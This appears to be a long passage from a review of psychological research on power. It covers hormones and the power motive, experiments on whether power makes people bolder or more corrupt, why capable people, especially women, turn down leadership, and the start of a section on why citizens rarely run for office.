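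Earlier positive findings deserve similar caution. Nave, Nadler and colleagues (2018), in *Single-dose testosterone administration increases men's preference for status goods*, reported an effect that fits the theory well, and it was not among the nine main tests in the large trial. But in 2017 Nave and other colleagues had reported that testosterone made 243 men worse at puzzles like these, and the larger study did not confirm that result. Hormone experiments are expensive, so researchers tend to measure many things in a few people, which makes it more likely that a striking result will appear by chance.

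A single dose can't show what years of higher testosterone would do, or what testosterone does before birth or during puberty. The indirect evidence about early exposure is weak. In *Do sex hormones at birth predict later-life economic preferences?*, people with more testosterone at birth were less likely to choose a competitive payment scheme later in life, by 9 percentage points for each standard deviation. The theory predicts the opposite, and with only 205 people and several preferences tested, the result may be due to chance.

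Köllner, Puelschen and colleagues (2022), in *The Ulna-to-Fibula Ratio as a Marker of Organizational Hormone Effects*, used the relative length of a forearm bone and a lower-leg bone as a sign of hormone exposure during development. As they predicted, this ratio was linked to a restrained form of the implicit power motive, but only after they excluded outliers. They did not replicate an earlier link between the ratio and the power motive itself.

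### Who responds to winning?

Winning a game matters more to some people than to others, so their hormones may respond to it differently. To test this, Oliver Schultheiss and his colleagues measured participants' implicit power motive from their stories about pictures. The participants then competed in tests of speed, but weren't told that the researchers had chosen the winners in advance.

The first of these experiments involved 42 male students, who also imagined winning before the contest began. *Implicit Power Motivation Predicts Men's Testosterone Changes and Implicit Learning* (Schultheiss and Rohde, 2002) describes the second, which involved 66 men. *Effects of Implicit Power Motivation on Men's and Women's Implicit Learning* (Schultheiss, Wirth and colleagues) added two more studies, at least one of which included women. Overall, men with a stronger power motive tended to gain testosterone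 after winning and lose it after losing.

In the 2002 experiment, this was true only of men whose stories showed little self-restraint (low activity inhibition). The pattern also differed in women. According to *Endocrine and aggressive responses to competition are moderated by contest outcome*, competing against another woman raised testosterone in women with a stronger power motive, whether they won or lost. Women's estradiol, a form of oestrogen, instead rose after a win and fell after a defeat.

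That paper also reports a larger experiment, in which 326 people won or lost a ten-round contest, alone or in teams. Winning raised testosterone in men who competed alone and in women who competed in teams. The effect of winning therefore seems to depend on the kind of contest as well as on the person.

Cortisol responds to contests too. *Salivary cortisol changes in humans after winning or losing a dominance contest* (Wirth, Welsh and Schultheiss, 2006) reports two studies, one in Germany and one in the United States, in which the response depended on the power motive. People with a strong motive tended to have rising cortisol after a defeat and falling cortisol after a victory, as if losing were more stressful for them. *The Relationship Between Multidimensional Motivation and Endocrine-Related Responses* reports a similar result without a contest. High-school students with a stronger power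 motive had a larger cortisol response under social pressure.

These experiments are good evidence that the picture stories measure something real, because people who write more about power react differently to the same rigged result. They are weaker evidence that testosterone causes ambition, since the motive was there before the hormone changed. Schultheiss worked on all the contest experiments, so the findings on testosterone need more testing by independent teams.

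### What brain scans can and can't show

In the two later studies by Schultheiss and colleagues, the contest task contained a repeating sequence that participants could learn without noticing. People with a strong power motive performed the sequence more accurately if they had won and less accurately if they had lost. They seem to have learned whatever they were doing when they beat someone, much as a nurse who enjoys winning arguments might repeat a tone of voice that once silenced a colleague.

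*The role of the dorsoanterior striatum in implicit motivation* connects this learning with the upper front part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps people learn which actions lead to rewards. In a 2008 imaging study, Schultheiss and his colleagues showed angry, surprised and neutral faces to 12 people with high power motive scores and 12 with low ones. The emotional faces produced stronger responses in the high scorers in the dorsal striatum, in the insula, which registers bodily feelings, and in the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps judge how rewarding something is.

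In 2012 Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues studied how people learn who outranks whom. Participants learned the order of power in an imaginary company and a similar ranking that had nothing to do with people. The hippocampus, which is important for memory, represented both rankings. Activity in the amygdala, which helps pick out what is emotionally important, tracked only participants' growing knowledge of the company.

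In 2008 Caroline Zink and colleagues studied people who thought other players were ranked above or below them in a game. Seeing a higher-ranked player increased activity in regions that handle attention, including the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which also helps with planning and control. When ranks could change, activity also increased in the amygdala and the medial prefrontal cortex, which is involved in thinking about other people. The brain's responses to results that affected rank were comparable to its responses to money.

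These studies show that people keep track of rank and can find it rewarding to rise. They don't identify who wants power, because each of these regions has many functions. Suppose the striatum responds in 80% of tasks in which people enjoy power and in 40% of other tasks, such as those involving food, money or praise. If 20 of 100 tasks involve enjoying power, the striatum will respond in 16 of them and in 32 of the other 80. Only a third of its responses (16 of 48) would then come from tasks in which people enjoy power.

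A strong response to a superior's face could likewise mean envy, fear or admiration. Scans are more informative when researchers also measure the motive independently, as Schultheiss and his colleagues did, but their comparison of 12 people with 12 others was too small to reliably estimate the size of the difference.

### How much of the difference between people is biological?

Hormone levels explain very little of why some people seek rank more than others. Taken at face value, the correlations of 0.07 and 0.09 that Grebe and colleagues found mean that testosterone accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Its interaction with cortisol adds about 0.4%, and both figures may be inflated or due to chance.

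Biology as a whole may still matter. Twin studies suggest that genes account for roughly a quarter of the differences in who holds leadership positions. But genes could help people become leaders without making them want power, for example by making them healthier, more sociable or better at their jobs. Researchers have not yet traced much of this genetic influence to any particular hormone or part of the brain.

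## Does holding power change people?

Suppose the staff nurse becomes head nurse, and a year later her old friends say she interrupts more, decides faster and no longer notices when someone is upset. Power may have changed her, managers may have chosen her because she was already like that, or she may always have wanted to interrupt people and can now get away with it. Psychologists can't tell these explanations apart by watching head nurses at work, so they have relied mostly on experiments that assign power at random.

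### Boldness and caution

In 2003 Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed the approach-inhibition theory, which has guided most of this research. They argued that powerful people have more resources and face less interference, so they look for rewards, feel good, think quickly and act with little restraint (approach). People without power depend on others who can punish them, so they watch for threats, feel worse, think carefully and hold back (inhibition). For example, a head nurse who finds the staff room too cold might turn up the heating, while a trainee might wonder whether she is allowed to.

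The theory predicts that power makes people bolder, but not necessarily worse. A bolder person might take more than her share or give more than others do.

### Blackjack, a fan and a shared pool

In *From Power to Action*, Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee (2003) tested the theory with two methods that are now standard. One is to give people real control over others. In the first experiment, 32 students and university staff came to the laboratory in groups of two or three. One person in each group became the manager, who would direct the others in building a Lego model, evaluate them and divide a $15 bonus. The experimenters said they had chosen the manager based on a leadership questionnaire, but they had chosen at random.

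Before any building began, everyone played one hand of simulated blackjack. They held 16 points against a dealer showing a 10, a hand that usually loses but has better odds if the player takes another card. Twelve of the 13 managers (92%) took a card, compared with 11 of the 19 subordinates (58%) and 10 of the 17 people in a separate group with no roles (59%). Being in charge seemed to make people bolder, while being a subordinate seemed to make little difference.

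The other method is to ask people to remember having power. Psychologists call this priming, because the memory is supposed to activate feelings and habits that go with power. In the second experiment, 66 students wrote about either a time when they had power over someone or a time when someone had power over them. Those who remembered having power also divided lottery tickets between themselves and another participant. Each student sat at a desk with a fan blowing straight at them, and nobody had said whether they could touch it. Of those who remembered having power, 69% moved the fan or turned it off, compared with 42% of those who remembered being under someone's power.

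In the third experiment, 155 business students wrote about one of these experiences or about the previous day. Some could then take up to 10 points from a shared pool, and others could contribute up to 10 points to such a pool.

| What the students remembered | Average taken | Average given |
|---|---|---|
| Having power over someone | 7.20 | 5.38 |
| The previous day | 6.70 | 4.14 |
| Someone having power over them | 6.33 | 3.84 |

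Students who remembered having power took more and gave more, as the theory predicts. Only the difference in giving was reliable by itself, so the experiment is better evidence that power makes people more generous than that it makes them greedier.

These experiments were small. If one more manager had declined a card, or one more student who remembered having power had put up with the fan, that experiment's result would not have been statistically significant by the usual test. The managers had also just heard that they were the best suited to lead, and the praise could have emboldened them.

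### Which effects have lasted?

Asking people to recall a memory costs little, so many researchers have used the method. But people who have just written a page about being in charge may guess how the experimenter expects them to behave. *Interpersonal Power* (Sturm and Antonakis, 2015) argues that much of the experimental evidence has this problem, known as a demand effect. None of the students in the fan experiment said they suspected a connection between the essay and the fan, but people can respond to a hint without noticing it.

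Experimenters may also give hints without meaning to. Erin Heerey and Thandiwe Gilder tested this possibility in five experiments using memories and ideas of social power, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Experimenters' Expectations May Shape Priming Results*. An experiment with 1,632 people, described in *Power Manipulation Methods and Demand Effects* (Khademi, 2020), compared priming with real control over resources. It also compared what people said about taking risks with the risks they took for money. The paper that followed, *The problem of demand effects in power studies* (Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues, 2021), called for researchers to move beyond priming.

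In 2009 Joris Lammers, Janka Stoker and Diederik Stapel reported a well-known priming experiment with 113 people that separated power as influence from power as autonomy. They found that the two had opposite effects on stereotyping but both made people bolder. *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* describes a direct repeat with 295 people, in which the effects on boldness did not appear. People primed with influence still stereotyped less than people primed with autonomy, but neither group differed reliably from a comparison group, and the effects were much smaller than in the original.

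Levelt (2013), who chaired the inquiry into Stapel's fraud, reports that it examined all 137 of Stapel's publications and found 55 to be fraudulent, with serious evidence of fraud in another 10. Those totals don't show whether the 2009 paper is among those 65. Sturm and Antonakis still listed its definition of power among the standard ones in 2015, so they apparently didn't regard it as discredited. Either way, the replication is the safer guide because it uses new data from a larger sample.

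Lammers and other researchers have defended the recall method. In their experiments, its effects on confidence, disobedience and unethical behaviour depended on how easily participants recalled the memory. They suggest that some replications fail because participants struggle to think of an example. A student who has never been in charge of anyone might have this problem. But researchers would need to measure this difficulty in advance, or they could use it to excuse any failed replication.

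The evidence for power posing is weaker than its fame suggests. In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported that people who briefly held an expansive posture felt more powerful, took more risks, and had higher testosterone and lower cortisol. In 2015 Ranehill, Dreber and colleagues found no effect on hormones or risk tolerance in a larger sample. Amy Cuddy's *State of the science* defends the effect on feelings, citing a meta-analysis of six preregistered studies that found people did feel more powerful. That evidence is fairly good, but a demand effect is most likely for feelings, since people told to adopt a powerful pose can guess that they will be asked how powerful they feel.

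Researchers also dispute whether power makes people more patient. Joshi and Fast reported in 2013 that powerful people were more willing to wait for a larger reward, but Zhang and Smith questioned the finding in 2018. If power did make people more patient, that would be hard to reconcile with a theory in which the powerful grab rewards quickly.

### Hundreds of studies together

The largest review is more favourable to the theory. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis led by Tyler Sabey, combines results from 432 manuscripts and 269,534 people. Sabey and colleagues found that power was linked to all the predicted kinds of approach and inhibition, but more strongly to approach, which fits the blackjack result. Power seemed to affect behaviour mostly through people's emotions, and less through what they noticed or how they thought.

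Combining so many studies reduces random error, but it doesn't remove demand effects or correct for unpublished failures. The replication of Lammers's experiment therefore still counts against priming, even if the theory is accurate about people who hold real power.

Some evidence also suggests that holding a position of power makes people cautious. Wei and Jiao (2024), in *Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, combined 154 studies published between 2003 and 2023 and separated the power people had from the power they felt. They found that people with more actual power tended to feel more powerful, which made them bolder and less inhibited, but that actual power was also directly linked to more inhibition. A new head nurse may feel free to speak her mind and still choose her words carefully because she is responsible for the ward.

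In *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, Zhu, He and Sun (2024) looked at 48 papers covering 14,871 people and found that a temporary sense of power had no significant average effect on how helpful people were. The effect varied with how visible the helpful behaviour was to others and with the kind of appeal people received, but not with the method researchers used to make people feel powerful.

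### Leaders who set other people's pay

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues gave people real control over other people's money instead of priming them. In their first experiment, they randomly assigned 162 of 478 Swiss business students to be leaders. Each leader had one or three followers in the same room, who didn't know who their leader was. By default, a leader with one follower earned 220 points and the follower earned 190. The leader could make their pay more equal by giving up 10 points, which gave the follower 20 more, or take an extra 50 points, which reduced the follower's earnings by 60.

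Some leaders also had a fourth option, which gave them an extra 150 points and cost their followers 180 in total. The table shows the estimated chance that a leader would take extra money at her followers' expense.

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Bendahan and colleagues found that leaders with more followers or more options were more likely to enrich themselves, although the group as a whole lost money each time they did. They conclude that power corrupts.

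In one model, power can lead a leader to take more money by reducing her discomfort at going beyond social norms. Her satisfaction is L + lx − d(p) × max(x − n, 0), where L is her starting pay, x is how far she goes in taking money, l is what she gains from each step, n is the most that social norms allow her to take, and d(p) is her discomfort at each step beyond n, which depends on her power, p. If a step adds 5 points to her satisfaction but causes discomfort worth 6, she stops at the norm. If power reduces the discomfort to 4, she keeps going.

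But a leader might also take more money without any change in her conscience. Suppose that breaking the norm feels as bad to her as losing 100 points, however much she takes. She would refuse an extra 50 points but accept an extra 150, so adding the fourth option would make an honest leader corrupt. Having more followers also changes the choice, because three people lose 20 points each instead of one person losing 60. Some leaders may find that easier to justify.

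In a second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues asked students what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% chose the option that enriched the leader at the follower's expense. The researchers then made 168 of the students leaders for three stages of five decisions each. Everyone began with one follower and three options. In the second stage, 72 randomly chosen leaders got two more followers, and in the third they also got a more lucrative option.

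The estimated probability that these leaders would take extra money in all five decisions rose from 20% in the first stage to 25% in the second and 39% in the third. Among the other leaders, it stayed between 13% and 15%. The rise from 20% to 25% could be due to chance. Most of the increase came in the third stage, when leaders could take more money, as we would expect if temptation were responsible.

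Many leaders also broke their own rules. Of the leaders who had said beforehand that a responsible leader would not take the extra money, 81% of those with more power took it at least once in the last two stages, compared with 53% of those whose power never increased. The second figure suggests that even a little unchecked control is enough to lead many people to break their own rules.

A later experiment helps to show whether power changes people or just gives them more temptation. *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019) reports that having power over others increased self-interested behaviour even outside the setting in which people held it, which a larger temptation in the original game can't explain. It also reports suggestive evidence that power over others made people rely less on moral principles in their reasoning.

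Bendahan and colleagues report that the effect of power was more than twice as large in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low. Mead (2018) suggests that power may corrupt people by making them more narcissistic, especially more entitled, and that this increase should be largest in people with high testosterone. Other findings about testosterone have held up poorly, so the result needs a larger test before anyone relies on it.

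### Does power reveal what people already want?

A rival view holds that power frees people to pursue the aims they already have, rather than giving them new ones. In *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), Sabey compares power to caffeine, which "enhances or ignites what would normally be there."

The two views lead to different predictions. Suppose a kind nurse would share 6 of 10 biscuits with a colleague, and a selfish one would share 4. If power makes everyone more selfish, they might share 5 and 3 after a promotion. If it frees them to do as they like, they might share 8 and 2. The average would still be 5, so a study of averages alone would show no effect. This may partly explain why Zhu and colleagues found no overall effect on helpfulness.

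Several studies fit the second pattern. Galinsky and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment by Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh in which power made people more generous if they tended to care about others' needs. In a 2012 study that Bendahan and colleagues cite, people for whom being moral was less important to their identity acted more selfishly when they had power. In a university fraternity, personality also predicted the emotions of high-status members but not those of low-status members, who may have had to hide what they felt.

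In a study by Bendahan and colleagues, leaders who had scored higher on honesty took less at the start, but having more power corrupted them about as much as it did the others. The researchers had expected honest leaders to resist this effect. Leaders who had acted selfishly in an earlier game weren't reliably more affected by power either. With 168 leaders, the study could have missed a moderate difference, but it doesn't support the idea that power corrupts only bad people.

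Whether power changes people affects how a hospital should choose and supervise a head nurse. If power mostly reveals character, managers should look carefully at how candidates treat people who can do nothing for them. If it changes people, managers should also limit what any head nurse can do without someone else's approval.

Evidence from real careers is scarcer. The German panel survey gave no reliable evidence that being a manager makes people more manipulative. A better test would compare politicians who narrowly won an election with those who narrowly lost, because luck largely decides which of them gets power. Researchers would need to measure both groups before and after the vote to detect a change in character.

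### The wish to keep power

Holding power might also make people want it more. If so, the term I in the inequality p(B + I − H) > C would be partly a result of having power, and a head nurse's enjoyment of being in charge would be weak evidence of why she applied.

Foster, Nagler and Thornton tested this with 128 students in Sydney in *Incumbency, Generosity and the Valuation of Power* (2021). The students played a game in which a "dictator" decides how much of her money to give to a "receiver", who can't object. The instructions used neutral names for the roles. After five practice rounds in which everyone played both roles, the computer randomly assigned each student one role for a final round. Dictators then stated the lowest price they would accept for their role, and receivers stated the highest price they would pay for the dictator's role.

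Dictators asked for about 40 to 50 experimental dollars (A$4 to A$5) more than receivers offered. If holding power made no difference, the two groups should have named similar prices on average. The gap is large because the students had only 120 or 240 experimental dollars. Economists call this an endowment effect, meaning that people ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it.

The gap was smaller among generous students. The estimated gap of 40 to 50 is for students with the smaller sum who had given nothing away in practice. It falls by about 0.58 for every experimental dollar they had given on average, so a gap of 45 would shrink to about 33 for someone who had given an average of 20. Generous students offered more than others to become dictators, perhaps because they liked being able to give, but they didn't demand more to stop.

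Students who felt more powerful as dictators were willing to pay more for the role, which suggests they valued more than the money. Those who said people can generally be trusted tended to value the role less, although this link was weaker. They may have worried less about leaving the decision to someone else.

The gap doesn't show that power is especially hard to give up. Other researchers have found endowment effects for mugs, chocolate bars and even household chores, so the students might have been reluctant to give up almost anything they had just received. They had also held the role only briefly when they named their prices. The idea that people want power more once they have used it also doesn't fit easily with the Dutch survey, in which top managers wanted power least.

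If the effect applies to real posts, a nurse who would not give up £1,000 a year to become head nurse might still refuse an extra £1,000 to step down. But the game left out the burdens of a real post, and some head nurses would gladly accept the money.

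## Why do capable people turn down leadership?

A hospital might offer the job of head nurse to the nurse everyone considers the best candidate, and she might turn it down. She didn't have to compete for it, so she must expect the job itself to leave her worse off. She may dislike having power over her colleagues, dread making decisions for them, fear losing their friendship, or want other things more. If the hospital knew her reason, it could try to change the job, which is easier than changing her.

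### How common is reluctance?

In a 2014 survey of more than 3,500 American employees, 66% expressed no interest in leadership roles, according to Aycan, Özbilgin and colleagues in *Reluctance to lead* (2024). They don't give the question's wording, so it is hard to tell whether those employees would have refused a post or had never thought about one.

Surveys of particular professions show how much the question affects the answers. *Gender disparities in Australia's specialist digital health workforce* reports that only 31% of the 599 people who answered wanted to reach senior leadership positions. *Differences in leadership ambition of women and men* reports that among 143 Dutch PhD candidates in cardiovascular research, about 61% said they aimed for a leadership position, 22% said maybe and 18% said no. Here, a leadership position could mean becoming a professor or leading a research group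 as well as running a company. If the only options had been yes and no, anywhere from 18% to 40% could have said no.

Aycan and colleagues define reluctance to lead as hesitation rather than refusal. A reluctant person is able to lead and attracted to the role, but also worries about it. These worries may come before or after she takes a post. Some people in the arts do the work of leading but reject the title.

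### Fear of power and fear of responsibility

In *The P‐Word*, Hull, Overbeck and colleagues (2022) treat power aversion and responsibility aversion as separate reasons for avoiding power. They propose that people with power aversion believe having power would make them immoral, cold, selfish and unjust.

A nurse might refuse the head post, even if nothing ever went wrong on the ward, because she has watched two kind colleagues become tyrants after a promotion and fears she would change too. Hull and colleagues' idea of power aversion concerns this fear of being corrupted. It is narrower than a general dislike of having power over others, since someone can hate giving orders without thinking that it will corrupt her.

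The evidence that the two aversions are separate comes from a small study, the University of Melbourne's *The New Power and Responsibility Scales*, in which 158 students answered new questionnaires about both. The researchers used factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people tend to answer alike, and concluded that they could measure the two aversions separately. But questions written to capture two different ideas often form two groups. The study also didn't test whether either aversion leads people to refuse power or, as in the six-country experiment, to pay to avoid choosing for strangers.

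The fear that power will make you a worse person has some basis. When Bendahan and colleagues gave leaders more power, many took extra money after saying that a responsible leader wouldn't. If people who have this fear refuse power more often than others, leadership positions will tend to go to those who worry less, though no one seems to have tested this.

Power aversion may also depend on a person's place in the hierarchy. The concept builds on research into people's everyday theories of whether others gain and keep power through coercion or collaboration. In *Theories of power*, people who compared themselves with those above them on the social ladder believed more in coercion and less in collaboration than people who compared themselves with those below. A trainee at the bottom of the hospital hierarchy might therefore think worse of power than she would after a few promotions.

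### Opportunity or responsibility

*The attraction of social power* (Sassenberg, Ellemers and Scheepers, 2012) tested whether the same power appeals to people less when they think of it as a responsibility. *Construal of power as opportunity or responsibility* (Scholl, Ellemers and colleagues, 2022) describes the four experiments. Participants imagined serving on the organizing committee of a sports event and considered 12 measures, such as extensive security checks that would reduce the danger of terrorism but disrupt the athletes' preparations. Some judged how much each measure would contribute to the event's success, while others judged whether it was ethically responsible.

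The two groups felt equally powerful, but those who had thought about responsibility found power less attractive. The difference was greatest among people with a "promotion focus", who concentrate on gains and achievements. The researchers measured attraction with both direct questions and a word-recognition task, which makes it harder for people to give the answer they think sounds best.

Spending an hour thinking about terrorism and ethics could make almost any job less appealing, so the experiments may have changed more than people's view of power. The same team later varied the description of the role itself. In one experiment, participants became captain of a two-person team and read about the role's opportunities, its responsibilities, or neither. As the captains worked, the researchers measured their cardiovascular responses for signs of threat, which people show when the demands on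 them seem greater than their ability to cope. Captains who had read about responsibilities showed more threat than those who had read about opportunities. Captains who had read about neither responded much like the opportunity group, so these Dutch participants seem to have thought of power as an opportunity unless someone suggested otherwise.

That may not be true everywhere. Scholl and colleagues cite a reaction-time study in which people from Western cultures associated the word "power" more with entitlement, and people from Eastern cultures more with responsibility.

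Thinking about responsibility also made people use power better. In other experiments that Scholl and colleagues review, managers who wrote about their responsibilities took fewer risks in a computer game than those who wrote about their opportunities. People who saw power as a responsibility shared more with others, and leaders in Chile and the Netherlands accepted more advice from an expert.

The hospital would probably attract more applicants if it advertised the head post as a chance to shape the ward, but a notice about duties might lead the new head nurse to listen more. It could mention the opportunities in the advertisement and stress the duties after the appointment. But the experiments tested reminders that people had just received, and nobody knows whether one sentence in an advertisement would affect how a head nurse behaves a year later.

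### Deciding for a group

In 2018 Micah Edelson and colleagues at the University of Zurich introduced a way to measure responsibility aversion from people's behavior. According to Lab Manager's *The Neurobiological Basis of Leadership*, participants could make each decision themselves or leave it to their group. Some decisions affected only the participant, and others affected the whole group. Participants counted as more averse to responsibility if they left more decisions to the group when the whole group was affected.

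Edelson and colleagues found that people needed more certainty to decide for others than for themselves. For example, a nurse might book a restaurant for herself if she is 60% sure it is the best choice, but want to be 75% sure before booking it for the ward's Christmas dinner. At 70%, she would book it for herself but ask her colleagues to vote on the dinner. The University of Zurich reports that this increase in required certainty was especially large in people with a strong aversion to responsibility.

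Responsibility aversion is separate from how much someone likes to be in control. An authoritarian leader makes most decisions herself and an egalitarian one often seeks agreement, but either may barely change how she decides when others are affected. Edelson and colleagues linked lower responsibility aversion to leadership and suggested that a stronger aversion may be typical of followers. But leading may also make people less averse to responsibility. A head nurse who decides for others every day could get used to it.

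*Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion* (Bao, Edelson and Hare, 2026) offers a different explanation for the same behaviour. Participants judged which of two circles contained more dots and said how confident they were. A correct answer earned 15 points, either for the participant alone or for each of the four people in her group. Participants were equally accurate in both cases, but less confident when the others' points depended on them.

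On this account, the nurse still needs to be only 60% sure of the restaurant to choose it herself, but her confidence drops to 55% when she imagines her colleagues eating there, so she asks for a vote.

Bao and colleagues checked two other explanations. One was that the larger total at stake for the group, 60 points, made people nervous. But participants were no less confident when they played for 60 points of their own than when they played for 15. The other was that people believed they did worse when deciding for others. To test this, the researchers told another 108 participants after each answer whether it was correct, and summarized their accuracy every ten rounds. The feedback made them more confident overall, but they were still less confident when deciding for the group, and the gap did not shrink with practice.

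In another version, participants could leave the decision to experts who were right either 70% or 90% of the time. A person who wants the best chance of a correct answer should do this whenever the experts' accuracy is higher than her confidence. If responsibility lowers her confidence from 92% to 88%, she should hand the decision to the 90% experts but not to the 70% ones.

The results fitted this reasoning. People handed more decisions to the 90% experts when the group's points were at stake, but there was no reliable change with the 70% experts. The increase was small, roughly equivalent to a rise from 50% to 53%. Most participants also kept more decisions than was best for accuracy, which fits the earlier evidence that people will pay to decide for themselves.

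A capable nurse might turn down the head nurse job partly because she underrates herself when others depend on her. Praise might raise her confidence overall but still leave it lower in those situations. The effect on careers could be larger, smaller or absent, because counting dots takes a second or two, whereas she can think about a promotion for weeks and ask people who know her work.

### What colleagues might think

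Zhang, Nahrgang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Capable People Are Reluctant to Lead*, asked more than 100 working adults about times when they had considered taking the lead but hadn't. Many feared for their relationships, and one worried that colleagues might "talk about you behind your back". Others thought they would look arrogant or aggressive. One said, "I don't want to seem like a know-it-all." People also feared that they would take the blame if the group failed, and that this could hurt their chances of a later promotion.

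The researchers then followed more than 400 business students working in teams on consulting projects. Several times during the semester, the students reported how risky leading seemed and rated how much their teammates led. Students who saw more risk were rated as leading less. Surveys of about 300 managers and their employees, which also used ratings from the people they worked with, showed the same pattern.

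Because other people rated the leadership, the results don't depend on participants' opinions of their own work. But none of the studies varied the risks experimentally, and a student who leads badly has good reason to expect resentment and blame, so poor leadership may have caused the worry rather than the reverse. The studies also mostly covered everyday acts of leadership, such as taking charge of a project, so they are less direct evidence about why people refuse formal posts.

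These fears may be exaggerated. Choi and Anderson found that people lose some respect for colleagues who seem to want status, but the link was weak among real co-workers. Zhang and colleagues' interviews suggest that newcomers and junior staff worry more, and that people see more risk in teams with personality clashes than in teams that argue about the work itself.

If managers ask a nurse to take a leadership post and tell everyone it was their idea, she has less reason to fear looking pushy. But she can still be blamed for a failed project, and that risk is part of the burden of the job (H).

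### Do women find promotion less desirable?

The best-known research on this question is *Compared to Men, Women View Professional Advancement as Equally Attainable* (Gino, 2015), which contains nine studies. In the first, 781 working adults listed their main goals in life, according to WAPPP Wire (2017). Women listed more goals than men, and a smaller proportion of their goals concerned power at work. Gino and two co-authors reported that women and men thought they could reach high positions equally easily, but that women found those positions less desirable. The researchers proposed that people with more goals expect a demanding job to conflict with more of them.

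There are serious doubts about this evidence. Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in May 2025, GBH News reported in *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). Investigators had found research misconduct in four papers, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Harvard revokes tenure of embattled dishonesty researcher*. Gino maintains her innocence, Fox News reports in *Harvard revokes professor's tenure in rare move amid data manipulation allegations*.

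The paper on promotion was not one of the four, but its data are hard to check. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #62* (2023), one co-author, Alison Wood Brooks, says she never had the raw data for any of the nine studies and has no data that could reproduce the results. The other, Caroline Wilmuth, answered "don't know" when asked who collected the data and whether co-authors had them.

Other surveys give mixed results. Among the Australian digital health workers, 47% of men and 24% of women wanted senior leadership. Among the Dutch PhD candidates, 68% of men and 57% of women aimed to lead, a difference that could be due to chance. *Do Predictors of Career Success Differ between Swedish Women and Men?* uses answers from 6,443 people in 2008 and 2010. Similar shares of women and men were very eager to advance, but more women than men were not at all eager. Women and men were promoted at about the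 same rate.

The kind of organization also matters. Kinahan (2025), in *Where and why do women lead?*, found that men preferred leadership roles focused on private profit, while women preferred roles that benefited the community. Researchers who survey people about leadership in general could therefore mistake women's lack of interest in running a profitable company for a lack of interest in leading at all.

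Even where women find promotion less desirable, the reason may be how they expect people to treat them. A woman who expects her staff to resist her will want the post less, and her questionnaire answers will look the same as those of a woman who prefers her present work. Meeussen (2021) notes that men more often work full time and do more hours of paid work, but this does not necessarily mean that women are less willing to make sacrifices for their careers. A woman who expects a smaller reward for extra hours has less reason to work them, however ambitious she is.

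Aycan and colleagues cite research in which women who anticipated resistance became more reluctant to lead, even without signs that followers systematically resisted female leaders. The women may have learned to expect resistance in earlier jobs. Mishra (2022) proposes that women who want power face more hostility than women who want status, because wanting status fits feminine stereotypes better. If so, a woman might seek her colleagues' respect but still avoid a post that gives her control over them.

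*Sex-specific determinants of leadership aspirations among general internal medicine physicians in Switzerland* complicates this explanation. In the study, women with higher career aspirations were more likely than other women to say they felt discriminated against at work, the opposite of what we would expect if unfair treatment simply put women off. Ambitious women may face more discrimination because they try for more promotions. Women's aspirations were not associated with having or wanting children, or with having adequate childcare, which counts against the idea that family plans explain most of the differences in aspiration among these women.

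Researchers could separate preferences from expected treatment by offering women and men the same post and varying what they learn about how the employer treats women. If the gap disappeared when women expected fair treatment, preferences could not explain much of it. None of these studies did that, so the evidence suggests that expected treatment makes some women reluctant but can't show how much of the gap would remain if they expected fair treatment.

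### What a better job could change

Some reluctance comes from practical problems. Aycan and colleagues mention low pay, frequent travel, caring for relatives, and a post that begins in the middle of a major reorganization. An employer can pay more, reduce the travel, or delay the start until the reorganization is over. If a nurse is caring for her sick father, the employer can let her work from home on the days when she prepares the rota.

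Whether such changes are enough depends on why she refused. Suppose the managers offer the head post to two nurses, and its value for each nurse's other goals is 6. The first would slightly enjoy being in charge (I = 1) but expects a heavy burden (H = 9), so the post is worth 6 + 1 − 9 = −2 to her. If the hospital shares out the weekend calls and makes the whole team answer for mistakes, H might fall to 5. The post would then be worth 2 to her, and she would accept.

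The second nurse expects hardly any burden (H = 1) but strongly dislikes having power over her colleagues (I = −7). The post is worth 6 − 7 − 1 = −2 to her as well. Even if the hospital removed all of the burden, the post would still be worth −1, and she would refuse.

But it isn't clear that the two aversions are fixed parts of a person's character. To find out, researchers would have to measure the same people again after several years, ideally including some who had taken a post in the meantime. In Bao and colleagues' experiment, people who handed more decisions to the 90% experts when the group was affected also tended to do so with the 70% experts, but the correlation was only 0.24. So responsibility aversion was only modestly consistent, even between two versions of the same task.

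Changing the job might also reduce power aversion. A nurse who fears that power would make her selfish may accept a leadership post if her colleagues can overrule her on the rota and vote her out after two years. Limits like these might reassure people who don't trust themselves with control, although they would put off people who want it.

Zhang and colleagues recommend letting people try leading on a routine project, where a mistake won't damage their careers. This could show a nurse whether her friends become distant when she leads, though the researchers haven't tested whether it makes people more willing to take a permanent post. Some who try it will find that they dislike leading as much as they expected, but the hospital will then know why they declined.

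Employers may not want to remove every doubt. Aycan and colleagues argue that moderate reluctance can make someone a better leader, because people who feel very little may be overconfident and insensitive to their staff. They offer no new data, but their argument is a reason for managers to ask a hesitant nurse again before appointing the most eager one.

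## Why do most citizens never run for office?

Most people never run for office. Some don't want to hold it, some dislike campaigning, and others want office but can't afford the campaign. A hospital can offer a nurse a promotion to head nurse, but to win a seat on the city council she has to ask strangers for their votes, spend months and money campaigning, and accept that she may lose.

### From a passing thought to a ballot paper

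In July 2026, 28% of registered American voters said they had thought about running for office, according to Change Research's *The Gender Gap in Political Ambition Persists in 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,006 people. In Verasight's *Seven in ten say they're unlikely to ever run for office* (2025), a survey of 494 adults, only 3% said they would definitely like to run, 13% said they might if the opportunity arose, 14% had no interest but wouldn't rule it out forever, and 70% said they were unlikely to run. Pew Research Center's *Who runs for office?* (2014) reports that about 2% of adults had ever run for federal, state or local office.

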